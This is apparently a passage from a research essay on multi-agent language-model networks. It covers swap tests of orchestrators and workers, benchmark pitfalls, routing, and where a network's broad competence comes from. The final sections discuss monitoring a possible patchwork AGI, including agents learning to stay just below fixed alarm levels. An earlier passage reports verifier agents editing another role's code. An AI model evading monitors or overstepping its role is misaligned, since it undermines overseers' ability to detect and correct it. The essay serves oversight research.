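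*SwarmBench* limits the orchestrator's own contribution more strictly. The orchestrator cannot use tools or answer the question itself, and the benchmark hides part of the task's context from it, so it is harder for a knowledgeable orchestrator to do the work alone. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) compared models in the orchestrator role and found that most could not keep several steps of delegation coherent. It describes Grok-4 and GPT-4.1 as respectable, with step success rates of 42.7% and 36.6%.

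These benchmarks never change the workers, so they cannot show whether better workers would have helped more than a better manager. A full swap test on ClawArena-Team would repeat the 12 runs with a stronger team.

### How a swap test can mislead

A benchmark that is too easy makes every component look unimportant. *COLLATOR* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 multi-agent methods on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and all of them scored between 96.3% and 99.2%. A single agent scored 76.0%, or 98.7% when told to reason step by step. Against the weaker baseline, any of the 11 methods would seem to have gained more than 20 points from coordination. A benchmark that is too hard causes a similar problem, because a better component barely changes the score when nearly every team fails.

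Scoring can also create a difference. In TeamBench, the pass rate was 35.4% for the team and 15.9% for a single agent with the same information. *Global Coherence* (2026) reanalysed the published runs and traced most of the gap to a file certifying that the work was complete. Writing this file was part of the verifier's role, but single agents often didn't write it. When the reanalysis counted runs that failed only because the file was missing as passes, as TeamBench's own leaderboard does, the rates became 36.0% and 31.1%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

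Instructions that suit one model can handicap another. Kim, Gu and colleagues used identical prompts for every model, and they acknowledge that separate tuning might have changed the results. In *The Harness Effect* (2026), a new software wrapper improved results for 30 of 48 combinations of model and task type, left 11 unchanged and worsened 7. All seven involved the three smaller models, mostly on tasks that needed a lot of orchestration. A swap test in that wrapper would therefore understate how well small orchestrators can perform. Tuning the instructions for each model in each role, with equal effort and on tasks outside the test, would address this.

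A model can also do work that belongs to another role. TeamBench used separate software containers to enforce the boundaries between roles. When the researchers relied on written instructions instead, verifiers tried to edit the executor's code 256 times, compared with 72 under enforcement, but the pass rates were about the same. In a swap test without enforced boundaries, a strong verifier might repair a weak executor's work, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the executor's ability didn't matter.

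The most common weakness is too few runs. TeamBench found that 28.9% of results for the same team and task changed between repeated runs. Its ranking of the 27 teams was so unstable that the researchers based their conclusions on averages for each role instead. Jiang and colleagues report margins of 2 to 3 points for their scores, but all eight SWE-bench scores with GLM-5.1 as the worker are multiples of 4%, as they would be with 25 tasks. If there were only 25 tasks, the true margin for a single score near 70% is about 18 points. This makes it hard to interpret one of their oddest results, in which GLM-5.1 solved 72% of the tasks with plans from the small GPT-OSS-20B and only 32% with plans from Claude Opus 4.6.

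The interaction takes the most data to measure. If the four scores have independent errors of equal size, each effect has the same error as a single score, while the interaction's error is twice as large. With 100 tasks and scores near 50%, the margin of error is about 10 points for an effect and 20 points for the interaction. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the effects would take four times as many tasks.

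Swapping whole models does not show which coordination job made the difference, a problem that also affected the comparison of the two sizes of Conductor. COLLATOR offers a more direct method. Its orchestrator writes a specification that gives each worker a duty, a model size and a list of earlier results to read. During training, the program changes one of these choices, runs the network again and compares the outcomes. Chen and colleagues also removed the orchestrator's control over each kind of choice. The largest loss on a general-knowledge exam was 3.5 points, from removing control over which results each worker could read, while the largest on algebra problems was 3.2 points, from removing control over the workers' duties. These losses are small, but the method could help separate the effects of the coordination jobs in other networks, including ones whose orchestrators re-plan as reports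 come in, as Cursor's planners did.

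## Finding where a network's broad competence comes from

If a network does nearly as well with a weak orchestrator as with a strong one, the orchestrator is probably not the source of its abilities. They may come instead from broadly competent workers, a person who planned every kind of task in advance, or a good set of tests that catches most mistakes. The result therefore doesn't show that the network is made up only of narrow agents.

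### Four possible sources

The table lists what each possible source contributed in eight of the networks described so far.

| Network | Human designer | Orchestrator | Workers | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Million-move puzzle (Meyerson and colleagues) | The complete solution | A fixed program | A small general-purpose model | A vote |
| C compiler (Carlini) | Tests, and a way to divide the search for bugs | None | A frontier model | Test suites and an existing compiler |
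| Economy of Minds (Qi and colleagues) | Tools and starting roles | An auction, and a language model that rewrites prompts | One general-purpose model with different tools | Known answers |
| TRINITY (Xu and colleagues) | Three roles and their instructions | A general-purpose model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained to route | Frontier and smaller general-purpose models | A worker in the verifier role |
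| Conductor (Nielsen and colleagues) | Four example plans | A general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters, trained to write plans | Frontier and smaller general-purpose models | Known answers, during training |
| ToolOrchestra (Su and colleagues) | The set of tools | A general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters, trained to delegate | Frontier models, specialist models and tools | Known answers, during training |
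| Research system (Anthropic) | Rules for briefing workers | A frontier model | A cheaper general-purpose model | An agent that matches claims to sources |
| Web browser (Cursor) | Instructions, revised between runs | Frontier-model planners | Frontier models | A compiler |

Every network in the table has at least one general-purpose language model among its workers. The puzzle network didn't use its workers' broad knowledge, because its designers had reduced the job to a single kind of step. In the other networks, the workers' broad knowledge is enough to explain the full range of tasks the network handled.

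Checkers also give a network breadth, though less obviously. The trained orchestrators learned only from questions with known answers, so the people who wrote and marked those questions determined which fields the orchestrators could improve in.

The designer's contribution to a network's broad competence is the easiest to overlook. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a comparison of agents, mostly used a separate software wrapper for each benchmark. One had prompts that guided the agent through reproducing scientific results, and another had a custom interface for editing code. An agent that passed ten benchmarks in ten such wrappers would owe part of its breadth to the wrappers' designers.

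*From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (Gu, 2026) offers a way to separate these contributions by dividing an agent system into six parts: the model, its memory, the software that assembles its context, the routing of tools and sub-agents, the control loop, and the layer that checks and restricts actions. An evaluator can keep the model the same and change, switch off or measure each of the other parts. Gu warns that the model and the context are the hardest to separate, because a stronger model can make up for a noisier context.

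Gu's parts suggest a variant of the swap test that measures breadth. The evaluator would replace a component with one that is competent in only one field, rather than with a weaker one, and count how many fields the network loses. If the evaluator replaced a network's orchestrator with a router that knew only programming, and the network still handled law and chemistry, its breadth would have to come from somewhere else.

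### Groups of generalists

Ngo's *AGIs as collectives* (2020) distinguishes three arrangements that people often confuse: a single AGI made of modules that developers train together, Drexler's system of services, and what Ngo calls a collective AGI. In a collective AGI, many individually generally intelligent AIs cooperate much as people do. They may start as copies of one another, and any of them can take on several roles.

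Ngo's model for this is humanity. Humans became a threat to chimpanzees because millions of them accumulated knowledge over generations and together became far more capable than any individual, not because any one human was clever enough to take over the world. Most of the networks in the table resemble a weaker version of Ngo's collective, with broadly competent members that may fall short of AGI.

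Firms also depend on having generally intelligent members. An aircraft manufacturer builds something that none of its employees could design alone, and its chief executive may know little about wings. This is good evidence against the claim that an organisation owes its abilities to whoever runs it, but it is no evidence that narrow members would be enough. When employees work to rule in protest, doing exactly what the rulebook requires and nothing more, output usually falls. Normally they use their general intelligence to fill gaps in the firm's plan, by noticing misunderstandings, covering for absent colleagues and doing jobs that belong to no department.

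Gode and Sunder's experiments showed that random traders can allocate an existing good efficiently. But somebody has to think of a new product, and customers have to judge whether it is any good. In human markets, people with broad abilities do both.

Ngo also argues that a person with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together, because evolution or training fits the parts of a single system closely to each other. But a group can redesign its procedures more easily than a mind can redesign itself. If he is right, a single model will tend to get more from the same computation, while a collective can improve without retraining its members.

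### Groups of simple members

Ant colonies have much simpler members. A queen lays eggs but gives no orders, and each ant responds mainly to what it meets. Foragers leave a scent on the way back from food. Those on a shorter route return sooner, so the scent builds up faster there and attracts more ants. The colony finds a short path without any ant comparing routes. Leafcutter ants also farm a fungus for food.

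Such a colony has a narrow range of abilities. It can forage, build, raise young, defend itself and move to a new nest because natural selection has shaped responses for those jobs, but it cannot work out how to do a new one. Its existing rules can also fail in unfamiliar circumstances. For example, army ants that lose their trail sometimes follow one another in a circle until they die. In the table, almost all of a colony's competence belongs in the designer's column, with evolution as the designer.

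Simple parts can form a generally intelligent whole. A neuron is simpler than an ant, yet the human brain is generally intelligent. A brain differs from an ant colony in how its parts acquire their roles. Learning adjusts the connections between neurons throughout a person's life, and training adjusts the parameters of a language model together towards one objective. Ngo would class such a system as a single AGI made of modules. A network of narrow agents trained jointly in this way might become general too, but people could then reasonably call it one system. A commenter on Ngo's essay doubted that there is a sharp boundary between one AI and several.

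### The decisive case

A network that handled a wide range of tasks with a narrow orchestrator, narrow workers and no ready-made plans would refute the objection. No network described so far meets all of these conditions.

Hearsay-II had truly narrow components, but it performed only one task. Before they used large language models, voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa came closer in structure, handling a wide range of requests with narrow components. A classifier matched each spoken request to one of many thousands of small programs, most of them written by outside developers. But a person had written each program, and the assistant generally could not combine several to meet a request that nobody had foreseen. It did the routing job but hardly any of the other five.

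Networks of small language models have the opposite fault of being weak without being narrow. The tiny workers and small orchestrator that Żywot and colleagues tested could attempt any question in a general-purpose benchmark, but answered fewer than a quarter correctly. *Learning to Compose for Cross-domain Agentic Workflow Generation* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) probably describes the nearest existing example. A model with 3 billion parameters plans the work and GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from 2024, carries it out, in fields including one the planner was not trained on. Both models are weak by the standards of late 2026, but both are general-purpose.

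A decisive test would need a network with no generalist parts, which is hard to build from language models because they learn something about most subjects from the same text that teaches them English. A cleaner experiment might use workers that cannot be generalists, such as a theorem prover, a route planner and a tax calculator, with a simple matching rule to assign requests. This network would probably handle requests in ordinary language badly, but an evaluator could be certain where any broad competence came from.

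### How to test breadth

A test of breadth needs to cover many unrelated domains, which a long list of benchmarks may not do. Xu and colleagues tested TRINITY on four benchmarks it had not trained on, and it matched or beat each of its workers on all four. But these benchmarks covered competition mathematics, programming, conversation and graduate-level science, which are close to its training material. On the three scored in percentages, it averaged 54.2%, against 52.3% for the best single model. Its lead on the mathematics benchmark was one problem out of 30.

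A high average can also hide narrow competence. Suppose network X scores 90% in eight domains and 10% in the other two, while network Y scores 70% in all ten. X has the higher average, 74% against 70%, but only Y is competent in every domain. An evaluator should therefore report the lowest domain scores as well as the average.

However, the lowest score is a noisy measure. If a network's true success rate is 70% in each of ten domains and an evaluator tests it on 50 tasks per domain, its lowest domain score will average about 60% by chance alone. Retesting the lowest-scoring domains on new tasks shows whether the weakness is real.

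The tasks should include some that nobody had in mind when building the network. The 2025 survey *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* suggests tuning an agent on household tasks and simple navigation, then testing it on mathematics and questions that require several facts. This checks whether the tuning carries over, but the tasks may not be new to the underlying language model, which may have been trained on thousands of similar ones.

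In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) tested the designer's contribution more strictly by keeping one agent's code, prompts and tools the same across ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, a set of mazes and a benchmark of command-line tasks. Adding an instruction to stop and report difficulties raised the average ARC-AGI-3 score by 1.4 to 7.3 points, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. The instruction usually helped in the mazes and made no consistent difference on the command-line tasks.

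Even with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, this agent did worse on ARC-AGI-3 than one with a wrapper built for those games. The wrapper only organised the agent's records and controlled when to restart, and it contained no extra rules or solutions. When Rodionov had a script restart the game after each loss, as the general agent's instructions already described, that agent recovered about 34% to 60% of the gap. A designer can evidently supply competence through procedure alone, so searching a network's prompts for answers would not reveal all the competence that people supplied.

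### Routers on unfamiliar tasks

Several groups have tested whether trained routers still choose well when the tasks are new. *SeLMRoute* (Perifanis, Pavlidis and Symeonidis, 2026) tests routers that choose among 20 lightweight models on 15 sets of questions. Its own router first estimates what a question requires, such as exactness or knowledge of recent events, then predicts how well each model will do. On familiar sets it scored 72.1%, about 3 points more than the best single model. The researchers then left one set at a time out of the training data, and later one whole field, such as mathematics or programming, and tested the routers on what they had left out.

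*Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on two larger collections, RouterBench and SPROUT. Its score is the quality of the chosen model's answer minus a charge for that model's cost, averaged over 13 levels of charge from zero upwards. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) tested three routers on three unfamiliar benchmarks.

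| Test on unfamiliar tasks | One model for every question | Trained routers |
|---|---|---|
| New question sets (Perifanis and colleagues) | about 69% | 65.9% to 67.3% |
| New fields (Perifanis and colleagues) | about 69% | 65.4% to 67.3% |
| RouterBench, net of cost (Torti and colleagues) | 0.662 | 0.657 to 0.716 |
| SPROUT, net of cost (Torti and colleagues) | 0.758 | 0.744 to 0.783 |
| Three benchmarks (*Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*) | 64.5% | 44.6%, 52.5% and 66.1% |

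Perifanis and colleagues found that every router they tested performed worse than always using the best model. The comparison slightly favors always using the best model, because they identified that model from its results on all the question sets.

Torti and colleagues traced one cause of failure in a common kind of router, which finds the 100 training questions most similar in meaning to a new question and picks the model that did best on them. When the new question's type was missing from the RouterBench training data, an average of 78% of those similar questions came from a single other type, and results on that type were often a poor guide to the new question. The router scored almost exactly the same as the best single model.

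The better routers in the study measured similarity between questions using the internal states of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model. This made them much more likely to retrieve questions with the same answer format, such as multiple choice. Most of the gain appeared only when cost was taken into account. When cost was ignored, none of the study's routers beat the best single model, so the routers were better at saving money on unfamiliar tasks than at finding a more capable worker.

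The routers mainly lacked experience. Perifanis and colleagues point out that a router may recognise that a question needs mathematics and exactness without having any evidence about which model is good at that combination. Their reverse test, on familiar questions, supports this. A decision model that was shown profiles of the workers and asked to choose directly scored 68.8%, against 72.6% for a router trained on the workers' results.

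Even with plenty of training data, routers mostly learn which models are good in general. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks and found that most reached similar accuracy, far below that of perfect routing. More data, larger text encoders and further training improved eight of the methods by an average of only 1.24 points. Part of the gap to perfect routing may be luck, because routing datasets usually record one answer per model and question, as Torti and colleagues note.

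### Planners and workflows on unfamiliar tasks

Planning can fail much more completely. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to write plans in a formal language. The model did well in the domains it had trained on but produced no valid plans for 500 problems from two new domains. Its plans had correct syntax and rarely broke the rules of an action, but they wandered or looped without approaching the goal. The test covered only one small model and two new domains, so it is weak evidence about larger planners, but it shows that a planner can learn how actions work without learning how to reach an unfamiliar goal.

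A low score on a new task may reflect the task's difficulty rather than a failure to transfer. *Difficulty-Aware Agentic Orchestration for Query-Specific Multi-Agent Workflows* (2025) reports that an orchestrator trained only on programming problems scored 94.7% on them and 54.5% on competition mathematics, and attributes the difference to overfitting. But the mathematics problems are much harder. GPT-4o-mini alone scored 90.1% and 51.6% on the same two benchmarks in tests by Wang and colleagues. Training the orchestrator on more than one kind of task raised its scores by only about a point at most, so overfitting had probably lowered its mathematics score by far less than 40 points.

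Fixed workflows, in which every task goes through the same steps, often do no better than a single agent. *Evolve as a Team* (2026) found that a hand-designed team scored below one agent on six of nine benchmark measures. After the agents themselves revised the team based on their experience, it beat the single agent on all nine.

The best result for a weak orchestrator comes from Wang and colleagues. They trained their planner on reasoning, programming and mathematics, and it learned to combine reusable patterns such as analysing a question from several angles, testing code and merging answers. Its training did not include science, but its workflows solved 41.6% and 42.4% of the questions in two science sets, compared with 28.4% and 34.2% for GPT-4o-mini alone. A fixed workflow in which the model criticised and revised its own answer did worse than GPT-4o-mini alone on both sets. An automatic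 search that adapted a workflow over 20 rounds with help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet only matched the small planner.

*A²Flow* (2025) argues that workflows from that kind of search transfer poorly to open-ended settings, such as shopping on a website. Science questions are an easier test of transfer, since the steps that help with mathematics also help with physics, and GPT-4o-mini already knew the science. A small model can evidently apply the same way of working in a new field when its workers supply the knowledge.

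### What one model can do alone

The single models in these comparisons are old or small. RouterBench uses models from 2023, and the best fixed choice for Perifanis and colleagues had 8 billion parameters. A network in late 2026 must be compared with much stronger models. GPT-6 Astra does extremely well on some benchmarks but much less well on others. *OmniaBench* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier models on general agent tasks from many kinds of application and also found that different models were strong in different domains.

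Because of this unevenness, a network with a good router could improve on a single frontier model by sending each task to the model that handles it best. The gains would be largest where the models' weaknesses differ. But every member of such a network would be a frontier model, and no network of narrow agents described here comes close to the range of one frontier model working alone. The timing claim therefore holds for broad competence.

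The claim remains open for AGI. A network of frontier models could fill the last gaps in competence before any single model does. That would count as a patchwork AGI, though a less surprising one than the name suggests.

The comparison also depends on which wrapper the single model runs in. GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score was far lower in the standard wrapper than in a better one. Compared with the lower score, many networks could look like a breakthrough even though a single agent with a better wrapper would match them. A fair test of timing compares the network with the single model in its best available wrapper on the same date.

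### Signs of a patchwork AGI

Besides tasks that no member can solve alone, Tomašev and colleagues propose that monitors track the difficulty of the hardest tasks that the most capable groups of agents can complete, and how often new collaborations produce a new kind of ability. Monitors would also look for "intelligence cores", stable groups of agents that exchange a lot of information. A sudden jump in what the whole network can solve would be most worrying if the agents were also accumulating resources and coordinating more closely.

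An evaluator could easily mistake an intelligence core for ordinary management, because reports pass through any orchestrator, as they did through the stable centre formed by Cursor's root planner and its subplanners. Finding such a centre tells the evaluator which agents to test, but the tests must establish whether those agents are general. A map of messages would also miss agents that cooperate through a shared store, as those on the Fermat proof did, so a monitor would have to record which agents read and write each entry. Tomašev and colleagues add that the map is hard to draw because agents may be copied, deleted or replaced by proxies. They also expect capable agents to learn to stay just below any fixed alarm level, so they recommend measures that change and remain hidden from the agents.

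### Oversight for each source of breadth

If a network's broad competence comes from its orchestrator, the orchestrator is the obvious place for overseers to start. They can test it with the best wrapper available, record its instructions to workers and interrupt it. They should repeat the test whenever the developer upgrades the orchestrator, because the range of tasks the network can do may change suddenly.

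When a network's broad competence comes from its workers, restricting the orchestrator achieves little, because a small router or a folder of lock files can replace it. The controls have to apply to the workers, by testing what each one can do and limiting who may call it.

If a network's breadth comes from its designers, it can do roughly what people have prepared it to do, and reviewing each new tool, role and rule should show how its range is growing. That review becomes unreliable once a model writes the rules, as happens in Economy of Minds and when Anthropic's leading agents write programs for their workers. Reviewers then have to examine that model.

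A checker that supplies much of a network's competence needs protection from the agents it checks, as Jiang and Lysenko's network showed. Overseers can also limit what a network learns by controlling which tasks have an automatic test, since a network improves slowly without a way to distinguish success from failure.

The hardest case for overseers is a network whose breadth appears only when narrow agents combine their skills. Overseers would have to test the whole network and also restrict the connections between its parts. Tomašev and colleagues suggest, for example, that an agent that runs code should not be able to directly call one that retrieves data, and should instead send its requests through a monitored gateway. Correcting bad behaviour would also be difficult. Ngo notes that when a group succeeds or fails together, developers may not know which member to retrain. One agent's attempt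 to learn a new skill can disrupt the others, lower the group's reward and so teach that agent to stop trying.
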